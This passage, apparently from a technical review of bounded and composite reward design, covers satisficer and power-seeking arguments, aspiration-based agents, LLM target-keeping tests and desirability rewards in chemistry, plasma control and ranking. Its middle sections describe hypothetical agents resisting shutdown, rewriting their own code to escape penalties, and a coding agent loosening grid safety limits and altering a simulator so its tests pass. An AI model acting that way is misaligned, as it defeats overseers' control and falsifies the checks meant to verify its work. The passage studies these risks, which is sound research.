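Protection against heavy-tailed errors also requires bounding each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a designer who instead averages the unbounded rewards and then applies a bounded curve to the average. This fails because a few responses with enormous scores can bring the average close to the top of the curve, and making those responses rarer and more extreme reduces the KL penalty to almost nothing.

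Some methods deliberately target averages, treating the average scores on all aspects as a point and steering it into a set of acceptable points. The mathematics goes back to a 1956 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) explains. In Blackwell's setting, a player repeatedly receives several payoffs at once while an opponent tries to interfere. The theorem establishes exactly when the player can force the average payoffs toward a given convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. In each round, the player finds the point in the set nearest to the current average and plays to move the average in that direction. After $T$ rounds, the average's distance from the set is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

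Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, adapt this idea to language models. Let $z_i$ be the model's average reward on aspect $i$ minus the KL penalty. With weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the target set contains all nonnegative averages for which

$$\left(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,k}\right)^{1/k}\ge c,$$

where $c$ is the required level and $k\le 1$ controls how far one aspect can compensate for another. With $k=1$ the left side is a weighted sum. As $k$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as $k$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

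Training then minimizes the distance between the model's average rewards and this set by using a series of ordinary weighted sums. Suppose helpfulness and safety must both average at least 0.6, and the model currently averages 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety. The nearest acceptable point is 0.8 and 0.6, so the next round puts all the weight on safety. If helpfulness later falls below 0.6, it gets weight again. The designer chooses the acceptable levels, and the method calculates the weights, which engineers found hardest to set by hand. Xiong and Singh prove that their method converges to the best achievable policy under their assumptions.

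But even the minimum can miss bad responses when it is applied to averages. Suppose half a model's responses score 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, and the other half score 0.2 and 1.0. Both averages are 0.6, so the model exactly meets a target of 0.6 for each. Yet every response has a minimum of 0.2 and a composite desirability of only 0.45, and half are unsafe.

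## Agents that aim for a target: arguments and small simulations

An agent that acts over many steps can go to extremes to meet a target in ways that a model writing a single answer can't. It can gather resources, check its work repeatedly, build other programs or change its own code. Several researchers have argued that giving such an agent a target instead of a maximum isn't enough to prevent this. Their arguments assume that the agent pursues the target as its goal. A model trained on a capped reward may not do that, since training only makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

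### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once the expected value of some quantity $U$ reaches a threshold. An agent that maximizes $U$ will on average produce at least as much of it as one that settles for less:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a maximizer of }U\text{ exists}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a satisficer of }U\text{ exists}].$$

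If the agent can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very good rules prevent this.

A commenter on the post described an agent that wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it gets 10 if it turns those down. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5, while a maximizer would turn them down and expect 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by becoming a maximizer first.

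The example works because the agent decides one move at a time. An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance can plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong's inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is one way to reach the threshold. If an ordinary plan also reaches it, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which the agent picks.

A cap avoids the problem in this example. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, both strategies have an expected value of 8.5, so the agent gains nothing by changing itself. Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to the expected value, whereas a cap applies to each outcome before averaging. Another commenter pointed out that this difference matters a lot. A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies Armstrong's agent, but it is worth almost nothing to the capped agent.

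Someone also objected that an agent with several thresholds can't just maximize one quantity, because the others might suffer. Armstrong replied that two thresholds $N_1$ and $N_2$ can be combined into one by requiring the expected value of $\min(U_1-N_1,\,U_2-N_2)$ to be above zero. The argument therefore still applies to an agent that must meet several thresholds at once. However, the combined threshold is stricter than requiring each average to exceed its own threshold, because it takes the minimum for each outcome before averaging.

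### Making sure

A capped agent may also "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has, a different weakness that Armstrong mentions in passing. Suppose an agent earns 1 if a box contains exactly 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and that after $n$ checks the chance of a mistake is $2^{-n}$. The next check raises the expected reward by $2^{-(n+1)}$. This is always more than zero, so the agent never stops checking, even though its target is finite and its reward can't exceed 1.

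If each check also lowers the score on another aspect, such as time, by 0.001, the agent stops after nine checks, because a tenth would add only 0.00098. Alternatively, the designer can ask for a success probability of 99%. Seven checks achieve that, and the agent gains nothing from an eighth.

The penalty on effort restrains the agent only if it covers all the resources the checks use. An agent penalized for its own effort might copy its code, remove the part that penalizes effort, and leave the copy to check forever. This avoids the penalty unless the agent's reward counts the copy's electricity and computing time as its own.

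### Do satisficers seek power?

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli proved a result that covers many ways of making decisions, including maximizing, satisficing and picking the plan whose expected value is closest to a target value. For example, suppose a robot can take a cherry or walk to a table with an apple and a banana. It picks at random among the fruits whose value reaches a threshold.

Suppose any three values are assigned to the fruits in every possible order. If only one value reaches the threshold, it belongs to the cherry in a third of the orders, and the robot picks the cherry in those. If two values reach it, the cherry has one of them in two thirds of the orders, and the robot then picks the cherry half the time, which again makes a third. If all three reach it, the robot picks the cherry a third of the time in every order. On average over the orders, the threshold therefore makes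 no difference, and the robot goes to the table twice as often as it takes the cherry.

Suppose being switched off replaces the cherry, and 99 outcomes that the agent can reach only by staying on replace the table. On average over all the orders, the agent accepts being switched off 1% of the time. A very low threshold doesn't help, because the agent then picks at random from all 100 outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, meaning that changing the values changes which outcome the procedure selects. An agent that stays on and holds resources can usually reach more outcomes, so most assignments of values favour doing so.

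The calculation assumes that the satisficer gives every satisfactory outcome the same chance, which is very different from choosing actions at random. A Pac-Man player who presses random buttons soon loses, while one who picks a random final state and steers toward it usually has to survive the first level. A satisficer that draws from a reference policy doesn't give all outcomes the same chance either. If the reference policy accepts being switched off 95% of the time, and both accepting and resisting reach the threshold, filtering removes neither option and the satisficer still accepts 95% of the time.

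The result also counts assignments of values without showing that they are equally likely in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and others on these grounds and expects many of the criticisms to apply to its successors. An agent acts on the values it has, so knowing that most rearrangements of those values would make it resist shutdown tells us little about what it will do.

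Thorstad illustrates the weakness of counting states with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If 1,000 of these states replace the single switched-off state, the random satisficer goes to Dreamland 91% of the time. Either designers can make agents safe by adding pointless states, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sensible agent would do, because it would see that the states are much alike. Thorstad also notes that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Showing that an agent would disempower people requires a further argument about its goals.

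These objections leave intact the narrower point that lowering the required score doesn't by itself make an agent more willing to be switched off. A designer who wants that has to influence which satisfactory option the agent takes, for example through the reference policy.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. In their model, the designer fixes a reward for outcomes in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. An untrained policy is useless but does little damage, while an agent that competently maximizes an unrelated reward changes the world in ways that people almost certainly dislike. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic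 if its value falls below a safety threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $s$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the probability that any given outcome is achievable, and $v$ the required probability of ending up with a safe one. The number of bits of information that the reward contains about the designer's true preferences must then be at least

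$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right].$$

The bracket measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve, so the reward has to identify many safe ones.

If 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million outcomes is achievable and the agent must end up safe half the time, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits of information. One human comparison of two responses supplies at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment would fall far short. But 2.3 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes, the size of a short book. Marklund and colleagues' conclusion that a safe reward is out of reach depends on guesses about how much information the reward would need in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest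 that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

It also depends on how far preferences generalize. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences have much more structure than either version assumes.

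The theorem does not require a reward that rises without limit, so it appears to cover caps and targets on outcomes too. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent could use the same trick to meet a target of at most two outages a month.

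A capped reward creates many ties, and the proof breaks them with a fixed list that doesn't depend on how the agent normally behaves. Under a KL penalty, the reference policy breaks them instead. Marklund and colleagues treat such a penalty as a limit on the agent's capability. They prove that, however little information the reward is allowed to contain, some combination of reward and penalty strength does better than an untrained policy, provided the best untrained policies differ in quality. Their proof doesn't show how to find that combination.

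### Aiming for an average

Some researchers have responded to these arguments by removing "at least" from the agent's goal. An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected total that equals a chosen value or falls within a chosen range. If an agent's goal is to harvest 100 apples on average, becoming a maximizer would make it overshoot. The designer can also set a range for the probability of success. An agent that should succeed 95% to 97% of the time has no reason to keep checking once its probability of success is within that range.

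*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for agents evaluated on several measures. The designer specifies an aspiration set, a convex set of acceptable expected totals for these measures. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The algorithm never combines the measures into one score. It needs a complete model of the environment, and the environment must have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one.

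Before acting, the agent finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures. With two measures there are three policies, and their expected totals are the corners of a triangle. Mixing the policies can produce any total inside the triangle, so the triangle has to overlap the aspiration set. With one measure, the two policies can simply be those with the lowest and highest expected totals. The agent then repeats these steps until the task ends:

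1. It picks one action freely, by any method. It also picks one action for each corner, which can pull the expected total toward that corner.
2. For each of these actions, it moves the aspiration set just far enough to fit within the totals that are still achievable after the action, and shrinks the set if necessary.
3. It chooses probabilities for the actions so that the moved sets average out to lie within the original one. It makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
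4. It draws an action at random with those probabilities, carries it out and observes the new state.
5. It moves the set again to fit what is achievable from the new state, and continues from there.

Suppose an agent with one measure wants an expected total of 10. It freely chooses a candidate action, A, after which it can achieve between 11 and 20, so its goal after A would be 11, the achievable value closest to 10. After an alternative action, B, it can achieve between 0 and 8, so its goal would be 8. Taking A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 gives an average of 10. Suppose A leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can achieve 10 to 22 or one where it can achieve 12 to 18. Its new goals in those states are 10 and 12, which average 11 as required.

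Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the aspiration set whenever the set overlaps the reference policies' range. The freedom in step 1 lets the agent act more safely, by favouring actions close to a default policy or avoiding states from which it could greatly disorder its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing even these risks as far as possible, and suggest making safer actions more likely instead. An agent with such preferences is also not covered by Turner and Tadepalli's result, which applies to procedures that depend only on expected value.

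Without them, a target for the expected value restrains an agent only weakly. An agent that should harvest 10 apples on average could toss a coin between a ruthless plan that yields 20 and doing nothing. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the total's variance low, which would rule this out but would not correct a flawed measure. The paper's only experiments test how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies.

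### Learning to hit an average

An agent with no model of its environment has to learn what its actions lead to. Q-learning, a standard method, does this by estimating each action's total future reward from experience. A maximizer then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The simplest aspiration-based agent aims at a fixed position $\lambda$ between the lowest and highest estimates at every step, where 0 means minimizing and 1 means maximizing. In a repeated choice among slot machines, the average return rose in proportion to $\lambda$. In a boat-racing simulation on a small grid, the relationship looked quadratic. In one environment simple enough to calculate, the return is $20\lambda^2$, so aiming halfway gives 5 instead of 10, which is half the maximum. A designer therefore can't tell in advance what return a given $\lambda$ will produce.

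Another version starts with the desired total and subtracts each reward as it arrives. When rewards are random, this can miss the target on average. Suppose an agent wants 10, and its first action brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 15, it has overshot and can't lower its total. If it gets 1, it collects another 9 and finishes with 10. Its average total is therefore 12.5. To average 10, it would have to finish with only 5 in the unlucky case.

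A third version does this by rescaling the goal after each step, much as Dima and colleagues' algorithm does. In tests it was less stable than plain subtraction. Early in training, the agent underestimated future rewards and compensated by taking the actions with the highest rewards. Later it learned that it was overshooting and began avoiding reward near the end of each episode. A variant with separately trained upper and lower estimates matched plain subtraction in the slot-machine and boat-racing tasks after a million training steps, but it did poorly in an empty room where the agent only had to find the exit.

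An agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates, whereas a maximizer only needs to rank its actions correctly, which it can still do if every estimate is 30% too low. The tests measured how closely agents hit their targets when the reward was accurate, so they can't show whether aiming for an average limits the damage from a flawed reward.

### Homeostasis and diminishing returns

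Living things hold body temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within ranges, which biologists call homeostasis. For such a quantity, too much is as harmful as too little. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has proposed the same principle for AI agents. One version gives each aspect a target, squares the distance from it and adds up the squares to get a penalty. Missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by 2 each gives 8, so the agent attends to whichever aspect is furthest off. This is Taguchi's loss function applied to several aspects.

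An agent whose aspects are all on target can stop acting, which Pihlakas regards as a safety advantage. This is plausible for a task with an end, but an agent that has to keep a building at 20 degrees indefinitely has a reason to stay switched on and guard its power supply. The sum of squares also still allows a smaller miss on one aspect to offset a larger miss on another, although it penalizes large misses heavily.

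Some aspects, such as savings, have no natural target. For these, Pihlakas recommends concave curves, on which each further gain adds less reward than the one before. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue for such curves when an agent's reward has several aspects. A concave curve can still rise forever, so it weakens but does not remove the incentive to keep increasing one aspect.

### Language models with targets in the prompt

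*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold quantities at target levels or balance two objectives. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small 2024 models that are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Each model played four text-based games ten times each, with 100 steps per playthrough. At every step, the model received the full history, including a separate reward for each aspect, and replied with one or two numbers.

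| Game | Task | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest steadily from a stock that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One level | Keep a fluctuating level near its target | Mostly successful |
| Two levels | Keep two independent levels near their targets | One level far above its target |
| Balancing | Divide up to 10 units a step between two totals | Everything to one total |

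Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but report no failure rates. Some runs went well throughout, and many others went well for dozens of steps before the model drifted.

In the game with two levels, the model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. It lost no points for a level within 10 units of its target. If a level was further away, it lost 10 points for every unit between that level and the target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then steadily raised one of them and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it consumed more and more, up to 325 units in a single step, and ended 10,978 units above the target. It consumed those 325 units in the second-to-last step, earning 325 points for them and losing 109,840 for the excess.

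The balancing game used a concave reward, the growth in each total's base-1.01 logarithm, and penalized imbalance. The totals started at 110 and 120, and a model could add 1,000 units over the game. Before any penalty, a model earns 337 points if it divides the units so that the totals finish equal, and 232 if it puts them all into the first total. If the reward were a plain sum of units, every division would earn the same.

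In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, then gave them all to the first total from step 11 onward. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 on the neglected total, and the imbalance penalty for that step was 460. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefit of balance improved the results, but some runs still failed. In one failed run, GPT-4o mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105.

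Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but the models were not maximizing their rewards, since the desired behaviour earned the highest reward in every game. A simpler explanation, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider, is that the models copied patterns from their own earlier replies. In the sustainability game, GPT-4o mini repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 long after the stock had reached its limit of 20, when the model could have harvested 5 units at every step.

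Pihlakas and Kuriakose also hypothesize that developers trained the models on weighted sums, which can favour pursuing one aspect and neglecting the rest. They suggest training with concave or homeostatic rewards instead, but trained no models themselves. BioBlue measures how well models follow targets in a prompt, and a model could do badly at that even if it had been trained on targets.

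## Desirability-type rewards in molecule design, plasma control and ranking

Chemists, fusion researchers and engineers at ByteDance have trained models on rewards that resemble composite desirability, with bounded scores and a combination rule that penalizes the weakest one. Their work shows that such rewards are usable. Showing that they also limit over-optimization would require training the same system on a weighted sum and comparing the two versions on a measure not used in training. Only one of the projects below came close to doing both.

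### Scoring molecules

A useful drug has to bind to its target protein, reach it through the body's membranes and avoid harming the patient. REINVENT, a program from the drug company AstraZeneca, uses reinforcement learning to design candidate drugs. Its neural network generates each molecule as a string of characters, as a language model generates text. According to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, AstraZeneca uses the program in most of its drug discovery projects.

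In the current version of Reinvent, described in *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses which properties of a molecule to score and a curve that converts each one to a score from 0 to 1. One option is the double sigmoid, which is close to 1 inside a range and falls smoothly on both sides. For example, *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design* keeps molecular weight between 200 and 500 daltons, while *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning* rewards weights within 60 daltons of a reference molecule.

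The user then combines the scores with a weighted arithmetic or geometric mean. Filters for unwanted chemical groups multiply the total by 1 or 0, so a molecule that fails a filter scores 0 even with the arithmetic mean, whatever its other scores. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) uses the geometric mean with equal weights, and *E-GuARD* uses a sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Loeffler and colleagues describe both options but do not test one against the other.

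REINVENT also keeps a reference policy, which it calls the prior. For a molecule $T$ with total score $S(T)$, training moves the model's log-probability toward

$$\log P_{\text{prior}}(T)+\sigma S(T).$$

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\sigma$ in place of $1/\beta$. The default $\sigma$ of 128 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.008, which is so small that the general limit $e^{1/\beta}$ offers no protection. In one test, Loeffler and colleagues rewarded molecules of at least 1,500 daltons, much heavier than ordinary drugs. The model quickly learned to generate them, although the prior almost never would. The score couldn't exceed 1, but ordinary molecules scored poorly, so the model had to move away from them to score well.

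### Curves fitted to existing drugs

In 2012 Bickerton and colleagues found a way to set desirability curves without expert-set limits. Their drug-likeness score, QED, covers eight properties, including molecular weight, solubility in fat and the number of rotatable bonds. According to *QEX*, the method plots how often each value of a property occurs among known molecules, which for QED are approved oral drugs, and fits an asymmetric double sigmoid to the plot. The score is a weighted geometric mean of the eight desirabilities.

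A reward designer could fit a length curve to good answers in the same way, but the choice of examples matters. *QEX* refitted the curves to molecules that act on one particular protein or protein family, and the new curves were better than QED at finding other molecules with the same target. QED also remains partly compensatory, so it can tolerate one unfavourable property when the others are close to ideal. *Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods* counts this as a strength.

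*DOCKSTRING*, a set of benchmarks for molecule design, compared optimizing QED with optimizing logP, an unbounded measure of solubility in fat. Raising logP was very easy but produced highly unrealistic molecules. QED never went above 0.948, a level that molecules in the dataset seemed to reach. When existing molecules already get the top score, moving away from them can't raise the score. This supports using bounded scores, but logP covers one property and QED eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

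### High scores for useless molecules

Many molecular scores come from predictions, and a generator can exploit their errors. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise these scores by attaching long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. The resulting molecule is harder to make and passes less easily through membranes.

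Such exploitation can be hard to tell from ordinary prediction error. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) re-examines an experiment by Renz and colleagues. Renz and colleagues split data on molecules' biological activity into two halves, trained a classifier on one half, and used its score, from 0 to 1, as the reward. They also trained two control classifiers, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. As the molecule generators raised the rewarded score, the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the rewarded classifier.

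Langevin and colleagues found a similar gap among ordinary molecules that had not come from a generator. In one dataset, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules, only 40 to 140 of them active. When they built tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, the failure did not appear. They accept that exploitation is still possible and that generated molecules are often unstable or impossible to make. A designer using a second reward model as a check should therefore measure how far the two models disagree before training starts.

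A search can also exploit a composite desirability score. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) looked for cancer drugs that block the protein EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through membranes. They scored each predicted property from 0 to 1 with a bell-shaped curve and combined the scores with a weighted geometric mean. The search found molecules predicted to do well on all three properties, but these molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs and differed greatly from those used to train the predictors.

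Yoshizawa and colleagues then added a condition for each predictor:

$$R=\begin{cases}\left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i\ge\rho_i \text{ for every } i\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the desirability of property $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. $s_i$ is the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in the training data of the predictor for that property, and $\rho_i$ is the lowest similarity allowed. With this condition, the search produced molecules with a structure typical of EGFR drugs. It also rediscovered gefitinib, an approved drug that Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed from the training data.

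Setting the similarity thresholds takes work because, if they are too strict, no molecule may satisfy them all. Yoshizawa and colleagues ran the whole design process 40 times per search to find a good combination. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the thresholds had to be low. Similarity is also an imperfect guide, since a small change to a molecule can greatly change its activity.

The experiment illustrates why bounded curves and a geometric mean are not enough when the predictions fail, since a molecule can get the maximum score on three properties that were all predicted wrongly. However, the experiment did not include a weighted sum, and the program searches a tree of possible molecules instead of training a network on the reward. No one made the strange molecules to confirm that they were useless.

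### C-MORAL

The closest of these molecular projects to language-model training is described by Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to edit a molecule so that its poor properties improve and its good ones stay roughly the same. Each property $p$ has a margin $\Delta_p$. For a property that should rise, the score is

$$s=\sigma\big(\alpha_p(v_p-T_p)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

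where $v_p$ is the new value and $T_p$ is the old value plus the margin. For a property that should stay the same, the score is a double sigmoid,

$$s=\sigma\big(\alpha_p(U_p-v_p)\big)\,\sigma\big(\alpha_p(v_p-L_p)\big),$$

with limits $L_p$ and $U_p$ one margin below and above the old value. The steepness $\alpha_p$ is proportional to $5/\Delta_p$. If it equals $5/\Delta_p$, an unchanged poor property scores 0.007, one that improves by exactly the margin scores 0.5, and one that improves by twice the margin scores 0.99. The model therefore has a reason to exceed the required improvement, but little reason to go beyond twice the margin. The smooth tails also avoid a dead zone. The total reward is the geometric mean of all the scores.

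Gao, Jeon and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because they expect a sum to push the model to extremes. This can happen if the best achievable scores $x$ and $y$ on two properties lie on a curve that sags toward zero, such as $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}=1$. The sum is then highest at either end, where one score is 1 and the other 0, while the geometric mean is highest in the middle, where both are 0.25. But if the curve bulges outward, as $x^2+y^2=1$ does, the equally weighted sum is also highest in the middle. The argument therefore needs a curve that sags toward zero, but *C-MORAL* calls the trade-off between drug properties "typically strictly concave", which normally means an outward bulge when scores are to be maximized. It reports no measurement of the actual shape.

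The experiment is more informative than the argument. It used both GRPO and GDPO, a variant that standardizes each property's scores within the group before combining them. Standardized scores can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean, so the GDPO runs used log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the minimum. The table gives the results for Mistral, one of the two base models.

| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity to original |
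|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean with sigmoid curves | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum with sigmoid curves | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Success means every poor property improved by its margin and every good one stayed within its margin. Strict success requires every property to reach a fixed standard.

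A weighted sum was therefore run as a control, and it left the model worse than before training. Differences in scale might explain part of the GRPO result. One property has a margin of 1.0 and most of the others have margins of 0.1, so that property can dominate a sum of unscaled scores. A geometric mean avoids this problem because rescaling a score doesn't change how the mean ranks molecules. But the arithmetic mean did even worse with GDPO, which removes differences in scale.

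Neither arithmetic run used the sigmoid curves, so the experiment can't show whether a sum of bounded scores would have been good enough. On the tyre data, that comparison favoured the geometric mean.

The success rates also come from the same property predictors that supplied the reward, and the evaluation used them to choose the best of 20 candidates for each molecule. If the model had learned to exploit a predictor, its success rate would have risen too. Similarity to the original molecule is better evidence because the reward did not score it and a program calculates it directly from the two structures. The prompt asked for minimal changes, but similarity fell sharply under both sums, while it held steady under the conjunctive rules. This evidence comes from one base model and five editing tasks.

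### Plasma control

A tokamak uses magnets to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that turns raw magnetic measurements directly into commands for the magnet coils. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained similar controllers in a simulator and tested them on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

Their reward uses three distances from a target: the average error in the plasma's boundary, the error in the position of its centre, and the error in its X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. The designer chooses a "good" distance, which scores 1, and a "bad" one, which scores 0.1. The general formula is

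$$f(\Delta)=\text{clip}\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-kx}},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad x=\frac{\Delta_{\text{good}}-\Delta}{\Delta_{\text{good}}-\Delta_{\text{bad}}},\qquad k=-\log 19,$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Subbotin and colleagues set the good distance to 0 cm and the bad one to 8 cm, which simplifies the score to $2/(1+19^{\Delta/8})$. An error of 1 cm scores 0.82 and one of 4 cm scores 0.37. A good distance above zero would have created an acceptable range. Training episodes end if an error exceeds 16 cm.

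A smooth maximum with a parameter of −5 then combines the three scores. The negative sign makes it behave like a minimum. In its usual form, it is a weighted average whose weights depend on the scores:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i r_i e^{-5r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-5r_i}}.$$

With errors of 1, 1 and 4 cm, the worst score gets 82% of the weight and the reward is 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. Oddly, reducing the two smaller errors to zero lowers the reward to 0.42, because the weights on those scores fall faster than the scores rise. The log-sum-exp rule in C-MORAL doesn't have this problem.

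The controllers worked on the real machine from the first attempt, without further tuning. In the second of two test sessions, the average boundary error was mostly below 1.2 cm and the plasma's centre was mostly within 0.7 cm of its target. The X-point's vertical error was much larger, about 4 cm, even though the reward gives most weight to the worst score. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real plasma, which no rule for combining scores can correct.

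They did not train a controller on a weighted sum. The task also leaves less room for over-optimization than most language-model training does, because the reward measures distance from the shape the operators want, and that distance cannot fall below zero. A controller could still exploit flaws in the simulator, but a test on the real tokamak can reveal this.

### Ranking products

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OneTrans-GSR*, describe a ByteDance system that chooses and orders the products, videos, livestreams and advertisements shown to shoppers. Reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. During training, the system samples 32 lists for the same request and rescales each objective $v$ within that group:

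$$\bar{R}^v=\frac{R^v-\min R^v}{\max R^v-\min R^v},\qquad \tilde{R}^v=\max(0.0001,\ \bar{R}^v).$$

A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. The reward is the weighted geometric mean of the four results. With equal weights, a list that is the best of the group on three objectives but the worst on the fourth earns 0.1, while a list halfway up the scale on all four earns 0.5. An arithmetic mean would give them 0.75 and 0.5, respectively.

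This differs from a desirability function because the limits come from the group rather than from what is acceptable. The worst list on any objective gets almost nothing, even if all 32 lists are excellent. If the lists hardly differ in expected clicks, rescaling stretches that small difference, which may be noise, across the range from 0 to 1.

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with plain GRPO and with GDPO, which normally standardizes the objectives and then adds them. The table shows gains over the previous system, as estimated by the reward model.

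| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |

GDPO gained most on clicks and least on sales value, the imbalance one would expect from a sum. It is the closest to an additive control, since *OneTrans-GSR* doesn't specify how the GRPO run combined the objectives. But the estimates vary considerably over the three days of evaluation, and Cheng and colleagues warn that they don't establish a reliable ranking of the methods. They also state that the geometric mean doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective, or that no alternative would do better on all of them.

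For rules about the mix and spacing of items, directly controlling which items were chosen worked better than rewarding compliance. The system broke the rule on content types in 3.1% of cases when it had a separate reward for following the rules, and in 0.1% when controls were applied instead as it built each list.

In a week-long test on real shoppers, the complete system raised sales per user by 2.63%. The test compared two ways of producing the scores that went into the geometric mean, but it did not compare different rules for combining them. One version used a single reward model for clicks, orders and sales value. The other averaged three such models and subtracted a small penalty where they disagreed.

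| Scores from | Estimated gain in sales value per list | Actual gain in sales per user |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 33.7% | 1.41% |
| Three reward models | 28.7% | 2.63% |

The version with the higher estimated gain brought in less extra money. Cheng and colleagues consider over-optimization a possible cause, though the two columns measure different things and the three models also used different parts of the data. If over-optimization was the cause, better scores reduced it, but the geometric mean, which both versions used, did not prevent it.

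## Language-model experiments with bounded score curves

A designer can transform each aspect's score before adding the scores together, so that further improvement in an aspect adds less reward once it is good enough. Several groups have trained language models this way. Their curves treat very low scores differently, which matters when comparing their results.

### From "good on every aspect" to a curve

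Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived their curve from a definition. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The reward model's formula already gives the probability of that preference:

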